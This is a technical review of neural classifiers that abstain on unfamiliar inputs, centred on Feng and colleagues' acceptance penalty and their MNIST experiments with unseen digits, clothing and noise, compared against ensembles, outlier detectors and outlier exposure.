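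The resulting distortion is small. When an input's label is certain, the network can reject it with the least loss by giving the correct digit 95% probability and spreading the rest evenly, which adds an ordinary loss of 0.05. With γ = 0.5, this raises the loss for rejecting the input from 0.30 to about 0.33, so the network accepts slightly rarer inputs than the ideal rule would.

### Simulations

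The ideal rule assumes that training finds the best possible solution. Neural network training doesn't guarantee this, so the revision recommends training from several starting points and keeping the network with the lowest training loss. Feng and colleagues used simulations with known answers to check how close the trained networks come to those answers.

In each simulation, the outcome follows a bell curve whose mean depends on the input, and a network estimates the mean and variance. The training sets in the revised paper have 1,600 observations.

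In one simulation, the inputs were spread evenly but the outcome was noisier in some places than in others. With λ close to zero, the boundary between accepting and abstaining should follow lines of equal entropy, and it roughly did for each value of δ. In another simulation, the noise was constant and the inputs were drawn from a bell curve. The boundary should then follow lines of equal density and move inwards as λ grows, and it roughly did. With more input variables and 20,000 observations, the trained models still separated high entropy from low and high density from low, but less cleanly. According to the revision, matching the theory on such data takes more observations.

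In a further simulation, the prediction model could only be linear, but the true mean was linear in the inputs except inside a small square, where it was quadratic. A flexible network for the accept-or-abstain decision learned to abstain inside the square. A linear decision function instead accepted nearly everything and became less confident only towards one far corner, where the predictions were fine. The protection therefore depends on a flexible decision function as well as the objective.

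The clearest evidence about the separate terms comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. The models predicted a numerical outcome from a single variable, with 100 training observations:

| Training objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss and cost of abstaining only | Abstained much more often than the other models |
| With information borrowing | Accepted more, but extrapolated wrongly beyond the training data |
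| With information borrowing and the acceptance penalty | Accepted a large region with consistently accurate predictions |
| Ordinary network with a separate outlier detector | Inaccurate towards the edges of the data |

The theory predicts this pattern, since only the acceptance penalty trains the model to abstain where it has no data. But the experiment is a toy example with one variable, so random draws cover the whole input space densely, including the edges of the data. The distances above show that random draws don't do this with 300 variables.

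### What λ stands for

Later work on optimal abstention gives λ a concrete meaning. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked what the best rule would be if someone knew exactly where familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from. Let *q*(*x*) be the density of unfamiliar inputs, π their share of all inputs, and *c* the extra cost of accepting an unfamiliar input instead of rejecting it. With δ as the cost of rejecting a familiar input, the best rule is to accept *x* if

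*L*(*x*) + *c* · π/(1 − π) · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) < δ

If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over a space of volume *V*, then *q*(*x*) is 1/*V* everywhere, and the formula becomes the penalised rule with λ = *c*π/((1 − π)*V*). In a space of volume 1, a λ of 0.01 is right if there is one unfamiliar input for every hundred familiar ones and the loss from accepting an unfamiliar input is 1 greater than the loss from rejecting it. If there are no unfamiliar inputs, λ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's.

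The penalised model is therefore optimal for unfamiliar inputs that are scattered evenly over the box. Shoes and unseen digits are not scattered evenly, and the unseen digit 9 shows the problem most clearly. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives essentially the same optimal rule and studies the case where one class is missing from the training data. Suppose an image has a 60% chance of being a 9, a 39% chance of being a 4, and a 1% chance of being something else. An accurate network that has never seen a 9 rescales the remaining 40% to 100%, so it gives the 4 a probability of 97.5% although the image is probably a 9. The paper proves that in some such cases no threshold on the top probability gives the optimal decisions.

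The optimal rule would reject this image because 9s are common in that part of the input space. The uniform penalty treats 9s as no more likely there than anywhere else, so the only reason left to reject the image is that it is somewhat rare among the digits 0 to 8. In theory, then, the penalty should help less with an unseen digit than with images far from all digits. The last paragraph of the revision suggests targeting the penalty with prior knowledge about unfamiliar inputs as a remedy.

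Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid separate densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their optimal score is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right divided by the density of inputs it gets wrong, wherever those inputs come from. The two approaches are closely related. If every answer on an unfamiliar input counts as wrong and *r*(*x*) is the chance of an error on a familiar one, then the density of wrong inputs divided by the density of right ones is

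( *r*(*x*) + π/(1 − π) · *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) ) / ( 1 − *r*(*x*) )

For inputs that the classifier rarely gets wrong, the denominator is close to 1, leaving the same sum of difficulty and relative rarity. Heng and Soh estimate their score by measuring how close a new input is to the training examples that the classifier got right and to those it got wrong. A training set of digits contains no misclassified shoes, so their method also has to generalise to shoes from other information.

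### Choosing λ from familiar data

Feng and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and measures the loss on the rest. The formula for λ contains the share, cost and density of unfamiliar inputs, but the data contained only familiar digits, which provide no information about any of the three.

With unlimited data, cross-validation would choose λ = 0. The loss on held-out digits includes only the prediction loss and the loss for abstaining, and accepting exactly when *L*(*x*) is below δ minimises their sum. A positive λ makes the model reject some inputs that it predicts well. For the second input in the table, the model would abstain and incur a loss of 0.3, although answering would have given a loss of only 0.05.

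With limited data, a positive λ can lower the loss on held-out digits. A network may be overconfident about kinds of digit it has rarely seen, and the penalty can make it abstain on them. But the best λ for this purpose depends on how badly the network predicts unusual digits and has no particular connection with rejecting shoes.

The revised digit experiment shows little sign of even this benefit. For networks trained on component scores, the test loss on familiar digits was 0.033 with the acceptance penalty and 0.031 with information borrowing alone, each with a standard error of 0.001. For convolutional networks, it was 0.027 in both cases. These losses gave no reason to prefer a positive λ, even though the penalty made a large difference on clothing and noise.

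Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that this difficulty is general. No learning method that uses only familiar data can be sure of coming close to the best abstaining classifier for every source of unfamiliar inputs. The same training digits are compatible with many such sources, which require different decisions. The theorem does not rule out the uniform penalty, but the penalty replaces the missing information with an assumption, so its success depends on how well that assumption fits the actual source. The method proposed in *SCOD* also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as those recorded while a classifier is in use.

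### Rarity and epistemic uncertainty

In the preprint, Feng and colleagues explain their digit results by saying that the penalty "explicitly accounts for epistemic uncertainty". In the revision, they say more modestly that it encourages the model to abstain on unfamiliar observations. The later description is better because λ/*p*(*x*) measures only how rare an input is.

Li and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data reduces, from unfamiliarity, which more data does not reduce. The distinction applies here too, because *p*(*x*) does not depend on the size of the sample. An input with density 0.02 adds 0.5 to the total in the table whether the training set has a thousand images or a million, although the million may include enough similar images for the network to answer correctly.

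The two do match in a special case, where a model makes each prediction by averaging the outcomes of nearby training examples. With *n* examples in total, the number nearby is roughly proportional to *n* · *p*(*x*), and the squared error due to noise is inversely proportional to that number. The reducible error is then a constant divided by *n* · *p*(*x*), which has the same form as the penalty if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Cross-validation might make λ shrink this way, but the objective does not ensure it. The match also requires equally noisy outcomes everywhere and a model that cannot extrapolate.

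*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) derives the optimal rule for abstaining on epistemic uncertainty alone. The paper defines this uncertainty as expected regret, the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. The model abstains when the regret exceeds a fixed threshold. The running example fits a straight line to ten points. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise in the outcome has variance 0.1 + 0.04(*x* + 8)².

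At *x* = 0 the noise variance is about 2.7, but ten points are enough to estimate the line there fairly well. With a cost of 1, the epistemic rule accepts inputs near zero because even a perfect predictor would face the same noise. A Chow-style rule with a cost of 1 and perfect knowledge of the noise accepts only inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, where the training data almost never fall. The penalised rule with δ = 1 and λ = 0.01 accepts nothing, because inputs near zero are too noisy and less noisy inputs are too rare. This rule adds rarity to total difficulty, so it can reject inputs where the model has little left to learn.

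Inputs with high regret also need not be rare when some regions are harder to learn than others. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-variable example where the true curve oscillates quickly in one region, the training data are sparse in a second, and the outcomes are very noisy in a third. When each rule rejects a fifth of the inputs, the optimal rule for regret rejects those where the fitted curve is wrong, while the optimal rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs rejects those where training data are sparse.

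Their experiments with real images point to the same conclusion. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected unfamiliar images. They measured regret with CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs, enough to estimate the true label probabilities. The two rankings were nearly unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far ones. The correlations were higher with other loss functions, between 0.22 and 0.53 on the same photographs, and on a set of faces labelled by apparent age, where they were 0.64 and 0.47.

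A low acceptance probability for shoes is therefore weak evidence that a method measures epistemic uncertainty. That matters less if the aim is simply to reject shoes. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for separating unfamiliar from familiar inputs is the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which does not involve the prediction loss. The acceptance penalty adds an approximation of that ratio to the loss, and the quality of the approximation depends on how well the evenly scattered random points substitute for real unfamiliar images.

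## The direct comparison on handwritten digits

Feng and colleagues tested the penalty on three kinds of unfamiliar image: the unseen digit 9, clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and random noise. They ran the experiment twice. The 2019 preprint covers single networks and ensembles of five, with and without the penalty, so it shows the effect of each remedy alone and of both together. The revision published in 2023 uses five networks for every method and therefore shows only what the penalty adds to an ensemble. Figures from the two versions are not directly comparable, because the networks and the training also changed.

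### The 2019 set-up

All the networks learned only the digits 0 to 8. The loss for abstaining was 0.3, which is the entropy of a prediction that gives one digit a probability of 95% and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight. The ordinary networks trained without the penalty and abstained when the entropy of their prediction exceeded 0.3.

The network receives each image as 300 whitened component scores. It has two hidden layers of 60 and 30 units and nine outputs, with about 20,000 adjustable parameters in total. A single network this small trains quickly enough for many repetitions.

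The published figures are averages over 20 runs, each with about 54,000 randomly selected training images. MNIST's standard training set has 54,051 images of the digits 0 to 8, so if the selection came from that set, all the runs used nearly the same images. The standard errors would then mostly measure how much the results vary with randomness in training, such as the starting weights, rather than with the choice of images.

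Feng and colleagues also paired the ordinary networks with an outlier detector called an Isolation Forest, which builds many random trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature until the points are separate. A point with extreme values ends up alone after only a few splits, so the detector marks a point as an outlier if it takes few splits on average to isolate. The paired model accepts an image only if it passes both the detector and the entropy threshold. Feng and colleagues set the detector's cutoff so that the loss on familiar digits stayed about the same.

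That loss is an average over test digits, with the prediction loss for each accepted image and 0.3 for each rejected one.

### One network or five, with or without the penalty

The last four columns give acceptance probabilities in percent, with standard errors in brackets:

| Model | Loss on digits 0–8 | Digits 0–8 | 9s | Clothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.0613 | 89.3 (0.1) | 23.5 (0.4) | 37.8 (0.8) | 61.9 (1.1) |
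| One ordinary network and outlier detector | 0.0618 | 89.0 (0.1) | 23.5 (0.4) | 27.4 (0.6) | 0 (0) |
| One penalised network | 0.0603 | 89.8 (0.1) | 28.4 (0.5) | 16.1 (0.9) | 1.3 (0.1) |
| Five ordinary networks | 0.0525 | 87.4 (0.1) | 14.7 (0.3) | 15.4 (0.3) | 27.4 (0.7) |
| Five ordinary networks and outlier detector | 0.0531 | 87.0 (0.1) | 14.7 (0.3) | 10.3 (0.2) | 0 (0) |
| Five penalised networks | 0.0512 | 87.0 (0.1) | 13.3 (0.3) | 5.1 (2.9) | 0.1 (0.1) |

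Most of the reduction in accepted 9s came from ensembling. Using five ordinary networks instead of one cut acceptance from 23.5% to 14.7%. Adding the penalty to a single network raised acceptance to 28.4%, a difference of more than eight standard errors. Adding it to an ensemble lowered acceptance only from 14.7% to 13.3%, or by about 14 images if the test used the roughly 1,000 nines in MNIST's test set.

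Penalised networks also gained more from averaging. Averaging five of them accepted 47% as many 9s as a single one did, compared with 62% for ordinary networks. This suggests that the penalised networks were individually more confident about 9s but disagreed more often about which digit to assign.

The extra confidence may come from the rest of the objective rather than the penalty itself. When a penalised network rejects a training image, the image adds 0.3 plus half the ordinary prediction loss to the total, so a worsening prediction raises the total only half as fast as in ordinary training. Pushing the network's entropy on training digits below the threshold also directly lowers the total. Either effect could make the network more confident on digit-like images. The preprint changes all of these together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

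On clothing, the two remedies were about equally good. Five ordinary networks accepted 15.4% of the images and one penalised network accepted 16.1%, a gap of 0.7 points with a standard error of 1.0. The combination did better than either, accepting 5.1%. Ensembling alone left 41% of the original 37.8% acceptance rate and the penalty alone left 42%, so if the two effects multiplied, the combination would accept about 6.5% (0.41 × 0.42 × 37.8%). The observed rate is consistent with that. The remedies therefore seem to complement each other on clothing, which would not happen if they rejected the same images.

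The penalised network rejected much more noise than the ensemble. A single ordinary network accepted 62% of the noise, compared with 38% of the clothing images. An ensemble of five ordinary networks accepted 27% of the noise, and a single penalised network accepted 1.3%.

Whitening may explain why ordinary networks did so poorly on noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, it varies equally in every direction, whereas the digits barely vary along the last of the 300 components. Whitening divides each component's score by the digits' spread on it, so it stretches the noise enormously along the last ones and puts it far from the training data. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes how confidence grows there.

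The outlier detector accepted no noise in either row, so on noise the penalised model beat only the ensembles without a detector. Feng and colleagues write that the penalised model had the lowest acceptance on both clothing and noise, but their own table shows zero acceptance of noise with the detector. The detector did not help reject the 9s. A 9 consists of the same kinds of stroke as a 4 or a 7, so few of its scores are extreme, and random splits take as long to isolate it as any other digit.

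The losses in the first column vary mainly with the number of networks. One ordinary network has a loss of 0.061, of which 0.032 comes from abstaining on 10.7% of the digits at 0.3 each. The rest averages about 0.033 per accepted digit. The same calculation gives 0.017 for five ordinary networks and 0.014 for five penalised ones. Averaging thus roughly halved the prediction loss on accepted digits, though part of that gain comes from accepting slightly fewer of them.

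The table also shows that the penalised ensemble must have averaged its members' class probabilities and then applied the entropy rule to the average, as a deep ensemble does. The preprint describes a different rule for combining models, under which an ensemble accepts an input with probability equal to the average of its members' acceptance probabilities. With that rule, the penalised ensemble would have accepted about 28% of the 9s, the average for its members, but it accepted only 13%.

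### An uneven result on clothing

The standard error of 2.9 for five penalised networks on clothing is more than three times as large as for a single penalised network, although averaging normally makes results steadier. It matters for the comparison with the strongest competitor, five ordinary networks with an outlier detector:

- difference in acceptance: 10.28 − 5.10 = 5.18 points
- standard error of the difference: √(2.92² + 0.20²) = 2.93 points
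- ratio: 5.18 / 2.93 = 1.8

A ratio of 1.8 is just below the usual cutoff of about 2. The ratio against five ordinary networks without a detector is 3.5.

This test assumes that the average over 20 runs roughly follows a bell curve, which it probably doesn't here. A standard error of 2.9 over 20 runs means a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. The average is only 5.1%, and no run can accept less than 0%, so the runs must be very uneven. For example, nineteen runs at about 2% and one at 60% would produce both the average and the standard error.

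The noise column supports the same conclusion. There the average and the standard error are both 0.10, which is exactly what results if one run out of 20 accepts 2% of the noise and the others accept none. The simplest explanation is that one ensemble trained badly. A misprint is also possible, since a standard error of 0.29 would fit the rest of the column.

If one run did fail, the typical penalised ensemble was better than 5.1% suggests, and its lead over the detector was larger. But someone who trained a single ensemble would have had very roughly a one in twenty chance of getting one that accepts most clothing. The revision recommends keeping the best of several training runs, which might catch such failures. Its standard errors on clothing are much smaller.

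### The revised experiment

For *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, Feng and colleagues kept the digits, the three kinds of unfamiliar image and the cost of 0.3, again with 20 runs of 54,000 training images. They used two types of network. The first again passes 300 component scores through two hidden layers. The second is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so uses the arrangement of neighbouring pixels. It has two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

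They also added a version with information borrowing but no acceptance penalty. Its objective is otherwise the same as the full method's, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the penalty, which was not possible in the preprint. Every row reports an ensemble of five, and the last four columns again give acceptance probabilities in percent. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points for familiar digits, 0.4 to 1.0 for 9s and 0.5 to 1.1 for clothing. For noise, it is 1.7 for the ordinary convolutional ensemble without a detector, 3.1 for the borrowing-only ensemble, and at most 0.8 for the others.

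| Input and method | Loss on digits 0–8 | Digits 0–8 | 9s | Clothing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Component scores** | | | | | |
| Ordinary | 0.034 | 94.1 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.051 | 93.6 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Borrowing only | 0.031 | 94.2 | 21.0 | 25.3 | 24.7 |
| Penalised | 0.033 | 92.8 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| **Whole images, convolutional** | | | | | |
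| Ordinary | 0.033 | 96.8 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary and outlier detector | 0.043 | 96.4 | 23.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Borrowing only | 0.027 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| Penalised | 0.027 | 94.3 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

With component scores, the borrowing-only ensemble, the ablation without the acceptance penalty, was practically indistinguishable from the ordinary one on all three kinds of unfamiliar image. With whole images, it was if anything slightly worse on 9s and noise. The large drops on clothing and noise appear only with the acceptance penalty, so they come from the penalty and not the rest of the objective.

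These drops are also far too large to be due to chance in training. On clothing, the penalised ensemble beat the ordinary ensemble with a detector by 11.2 points for component scores and 10.5 points for whole images. Both differences are more than ten standard errors. The doubt about the preprint's 5.1% therefore matters less than it did in 2019.

The result on 9s changed more between versions. In the preprint, adding the penalty to an ensemble lowered acceptance by 1.4 points. In the revision, it lowered acceptance by 5.1 points for component scores and 8.3 points for whole images. The versions differ in several ways, including how Feng and colleagues set γ, the weight on information borrowing. They fixed it at 0.5 in the preprint and chose it by cross-validation in the revision. The revised description of the component scores also no longer mentions whitening.

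Whitening alone should not change which images the penalty covers. It only rescales each axis, so a uniform draw from the smallest box around the digits corresponds to the same image with or without whitening. But it changes the scale of each score the network receives, which can affect what the network learns.

The revised networks also accepted more inputs overall. The ordinary ensemble with component scores accepted 94.1% of familiar digits, up from 87.4%, and 21.5% of 9s, up from 14.7%. The entropy threshold let in more inputs of both kinds, so the increase for 9s does not show that ensembles became worse at rejecting them.

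The revision includes no single networks, so it cannot show whether the penalty alone still raises acceptance of 9s, as it did in the preprint, or how much of the total improvement comes from ensembling. The 2019 table is the only direct evidence on those questions, and it covers only the small network with component scores.

Clothing is a slightly unusual test for the networks that use component scores. A coat or a bag can fill the frame, including corners that are black in nearly every digit. Components fitted to digits carry almost no information about those corners, so converting a picture of a coat into 300 scores discards some of what distinguishes it from a digit. The convolutional network receives the whole picture, but this made little difference. The ordinary ensembles of the two kinds of network accepted 24.4% and 26.0% of the clothing pictures.

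### Text and figures that disagree

Two statements in the revision do not match its table. Feng and colleagues write that leaving out the acceptance penalty lowers the probability of accepting the 9, but in the table it rises from 16.4% to 21.0% with component scores and from 14.7% to 25.0% with whole images. The sentence is probably the mistake, because the table fits their conclusion that the penalised models accept the fewest unfamiliar images of every kind. They also write that the penalised model has a smaller loss on familiar digits than the other methods, but the borrowing-only version's loss was slightly lower with component scores and equal with whole images.

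The losses reported for the outlier detector are harder to explain. Adding a detector can only turn acceptances into rejections, and each such change raises the loss by at most 0.3. With component scores, the detector rejected another 0.5% of familiar digits, so the average loss could rise by at most 0.005 × 0.3, or 0.0015, but the reported rise is 0.017, from 0.034 to 0.051. With whole images, the limit is 0.0012 and the reported rise is 0.010.

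The preprint's figures stay within the same limit, with rises of 0.0005 and 0.0006. The revised losses for the detector are therefore probably wrong, or come from a different calculation. The acceptance probabilities in those rows may still be right, but the higher losses are not good evidence that a detector harms predictions on familiar digits.

### The cost in familiar digits

The penalised ensembles in the revision also rejected more of the digits they had learned to read. With whole images, the penalised ensemble rejected 5.7% of familiar digits, compared with 3.2% for the ordinary one. In the abstract of *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, Feng and colleagues describe networks that "abstain more for out-of-sample images". This is true, but partly because the networks abstain more on all images, including familiar digits.

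A fairer comparison would lower the ordinary ensemble's entropy threshold until it also accepted 94.3% of familiar digits, then count the 9s it still accepted. Neither version includes this comparison, but we can roughly estimate the result. Suppose that, after some rescaling of the entropies, the scores of familiar digits and of 9s follow two bell curves of equal width. The ordinary ensemble accepts 96.8% of familiar digits, so its threshold is 1.85 standard deviations above their average. It accepts 23.0% of 9s, so the same threshold is 0.74 standard deviations below the average for 9s.

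The unpenalised ensemble would accept only 94.3% of familiar digits if its threshold were lowered by 0.27, to 1.58. The threshold would then be 1.01 below the average for 9s, and the ensemble would accept 15.6% of them, compared with the 14.7% that the penalised ensemble accepted. On this estimate, nearly all of the penalised ensemble's 8-point lead on 9s comes from being stricter in general.

The same calculation for the other images gives:

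| Input and images | Ordinary ensemble as reported | Ordinary ensemble with a stricter threshold (estimate) | Penalised ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component scores, 9s | 21.5% | 19% | 16.4% |
| Component scores, clothing | 24.4% | 21% | 7.1% |
| Component scores, noise | 24.5% | 21% | 0.0% |
| Whole images, 9s | 23.0% | 16% | 14.7% |
| Whole images, clothing | 26.0% | 18% | 8.8% |
| Whole images, noise | 15.6% | 10% | 0.0% |

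The estimate assumes that the curve for 9s is as wide as the one for familiar digits. If it is twice as wide, the stricter convolutional ensemble would accept 19% of the 9s, and about half of the penalised ensemble's lead would remain. The lead on clothing and noise remains under either assumption. The theory of a uniform penalty predicts roughly this pattern.

In the preprint, an ensemble of five ordinary networks accepted 87.4% of familiar digits, while a single network accepted 89.3%. By the equal-width calculation, a single network with a threshold strict enough to match the ensemble's rate on familiar digits would accept about 21% of the 9s, compared with 14.7% for the ensemble. About two-thirds of the ensemble's improvement therefore seems to come from averaging the networks, and the rest from accepting fewer inputs overall.

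The outlier detector was allowed to reject fewer familiar digits than the penalised model. Feng and colleagues restricted it so that the familiar loss would not change much, and with whole images it rejected only an additional 0.4% of familiar digits, while the penalised ensemble rejected an additional 2.5%. If the detector had been allowed to reject as many, it would have rejected more clothing, though the published figures are not enough to work out how much more.

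An AUROC for each row, or a curve, would have avoided much of this guesswork. The revision recommends choosing δ by training models at several values and plotting the share of accepted inputs against the loss on those inputs, but the digit experiment uses only δ = 0.3. According to *probly*, the standard protocol for models that abstain is now to vary the rejection rate from zero to almost one and report the area under the resulting accuracy curve.

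Researchers were already publishing such curves for similar tests when the preprint appeared. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) trains on the digits 0 to 5, holds out 6 to 9, and plots the two kinds of error against each other over almost the full range of thresholds. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) compares its method with a deep ensemble on a full curve, which shows whether one method is better at every threshold or only at some.

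That 2020 paper also rules out using accuracy on familiar images to set the weight of its penalty, since accuracy can fall as detection improves. The same problem affects the cross-validation that Feng and colleagues used to choose λ, and they don't report its value for the digit networks in either version. A different λ would presumably change how many familiar digits the networks reject for each clothing image they reject, but results for a single value can't show this.

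### What kind of noise

The noise column has the most striking numbers in both tables, but neither version defines the noise. The preprint's table calls it white noise and the revision's calls it random noise. The definition matters because training with the penalty also uses random points. If the test noise came from the same source as those points, the network was tested on the same kind of input it was trained to reject.

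*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* notes in a footnote that training a classifier to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones is trivial with access to the unfamiliar images. A score of zero on such noise would show that the penalty achieves its training objective, but it would show little about unfamiliar inputs in general.

White noise usually means an independent random value for every pixel. If it does here, the test images are quite different from the training points, especially for the convolutional network. That network's training points start as random component scores, which the procedure converts back into pixels. The scores with the widest range belong to the broad patterns along which digits differ most, so these patterns dominate the resulting images. The images should look like large smears in the middle of the frame with almost black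 corners, whereas white noise is fine-grained and fills the whole frame. An acceptance of 0.0% would then mean that the network learned to reject smears and also rejected white noise, which is modest generalisation.

The gap is smaller but still present for the networks with component scores. White noise has the same spread along all 300 components, while the box around the digits is much wider along the first few than along the last. The noise would therefore occupy only a narrow part of the box along the first few components and could extend outside it along the last.

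"Noise" can mean different things in different experiments. *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (2020) tests digit networks on two kinds of noise and defines both. In one, each pixel is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In the other, pixel values follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Values below 0 are set to 0 and values above 1 are set to 1, so about 31% of pixels are pure black and another 31% are pure white. The type of noise can change a result considerably. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network detected evenly distributed noise much better than bell-curve noise.

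Rejecting noise is not difficult for a method that responds to rarity, even if the penalty's training points look nothing like the test noise. The Isolation Forest trained without any random points and accepted none of the noise in any of its four rows. Clothing tests the penalty better because it resembles neither digits nor random draws, and the detector still accepted 10% to 27% of it.

### Code and replication

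*pc_SPS*, by Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, contains code for reproducing the simulations and data analyses in the revised paper. Its scripts cover everything from data generation to analysis, so they should show exactly how the noise was defined. The preprint has a separate repository, ulm-guards. With both, another team could run the missing comparisons quickly, because the networks train in minutes. The most informative additions would be single convolutional networks with and without the penalty, and an AUROC for every model.

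No independent team appears to have published a replication of the digit experiment. The 2023 revision repeats parts of the 2019 experiment, but it comes from the same authors and changes the method.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares many abstaining classifiers, but only ones designed for a different problem, in which the user caps the share of inputs that the model may decline. The penalised model instead incurs a fixed loss for each input it declines. The benchmark draws heavily on a "Feng et al. (2023)" that is a different paper from the *Biometrics* one of the same year. The method in the paper it draws on adds an average entropy term to the loss of an existing abstaining classifier and has no penalty for accepting inputs across the whole input space.

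## Other digit experiments with ensembles and penalties

Several other teams have trained networks on digits and then tested them on letters, clothing or noise, without altering the images to fool the networks. Their results agree with those of Feng and colleagues for images very unlike digits, where penalties do slightly but consistently better than ensembles. For letters, the results depend heavily on what else the networks were trained on.

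### Printed letters and the size of an ensemble

The earliest of these tests comes from the 2016 paper that proposed deep ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each on all ten MNIST digits, then tested them on the printed letters of NotMNIST. They compared ensembles of different sizes with dropout sampling, which needs only one trained network. Dropout sampling averages that network's predictions over repeated runs, each with a random tenth of the hidden units switched off.

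The ensemble and dropout both gave low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster with each added network than dropout's did with each added sample, and many of dropout's entropies stayed near zero. Adding networks leaves the members' average entropy about the same, so a steady rise in the entropy of their averaged prediction must come from disagreement between them. Dropout samples all use the same trained weights, which probably limits how much they can disagree.

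The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I and on some forms of J, which look like a 1.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested on a mix of digits and letters, counted every answer on a letter as wrong, and plotted accuracy for the predictions above each confidence level. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high confidence, and the ensemble's was much better. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) showed that such a plot can be misleading. Squaring the ensemble's confidence scores improved its curve, even though it left the ranking of the images unchanged. Squaring turns 95% into 90% and 60% into 36%, so fewer wrong answers pass a fixed cutoff. Some of the ensemble's lead over dropout in that plot could therefore come from lower confidence in general.

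### Outlier exposure

A method that penalises confidence on unfamiliar inputs needs a source of such inputs for training. Feng and colleagues drew random points. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a large collection of real images instead. For a classifier with *K* classes, training minimises

average over familiar images of [ −ln *p*(correct class) ] + λ · average over outlier images of [ −(1/*K*) Σ ln *p* ]

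The sum runs over all classes, and λ is 0.5 in the image experiments. The second term is lowest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes, that minimum is ln 10, or 2.30. If the network gives one digit a probability of 97% and spreads the rest evenly, the term is 5.14. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on the outlier images. The aim is for its probabilities to be more even on other unfamiliar images too.

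For small images, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the web. A sample of 50,000 worked almost as well as the full collection. In a preliminary experiment with MNIST, training with outliers raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, from 94.2% to 97.0%. For networks that read photographed house numbers, AUROC rose from 97.9% to practically 100% against photographed letters and from 96.4% to 99.8% against small icons such as emojis, although the training outliers were mostly natural scenes.

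The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. Variety also mattered, as a classifier trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and colleagues report the failure with noise for complex images such as photographs. It is a reason to doubt the uniform acceptance penalty, because random points also have a statistical pattern that is easy to recognise. On digits, however, the penalty did make networks reject more images of clothing, so training with random points can be useful for simpler images.

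### Ten methods on the same images

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, tested a deep ensemble, outlier exposure and eight other methods on the same images. Their digit classifiers were small convolutional networks trained on all ten digits. The ensemble had five networks, trained with slightly altered copies of each image, an optional step in the original deep ensemble recipe.

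The table gives AUROC in percent. The networks were trained on digits in the first two columns of results and on Fashion-MNIST clothing images in the last two.

| Method | Extra training images | Digits familiar, letters unfamiliar | Digits familiar, clothing unfamiliar | Clothing familiar, digits unfamiliar | Clothing familiar, grayscale photographs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Photographs | 95.8 | 99.9 | 96.3 | 100.0 |
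| ACET | Altered photographs | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Generated outliers | Images from a second network | 92.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| Ensemble of five | Altered familiar images | 92.1 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 86.1 |
| CCU | Photographs | 92.0 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | 91.6 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 98.2 |
| Baseline, one ordinary network | None | 89.2 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 91.0 |
| Evidential network | None | 89.0 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
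| ODIN | None | 88.9 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Dropout sampling | None | 82.0 | 93.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 |

ACET is similar to outlier exposure, but it first alters each photograph to raise the network's confidence. CCU combines the classifier with separate density models of the familiar images and the photographs. The method with generated outliers trains a second network to produce images close to the familiar ones, and the classifier is trained to give these generated images low confidence. ODIN rescales the raw class scores and slightly changes each input before scoring it. The Mahalanobis method measures how far the network's internal features for an image are from those of each familiar class.

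The baseline misranks about 11 of every 100 pairs of a letter and a digit, the ensemble about 8, and outlier exposure about 4. The ensemble thus removes about a quarter of the baseline's errors, and outlier exposure about three-fifths.

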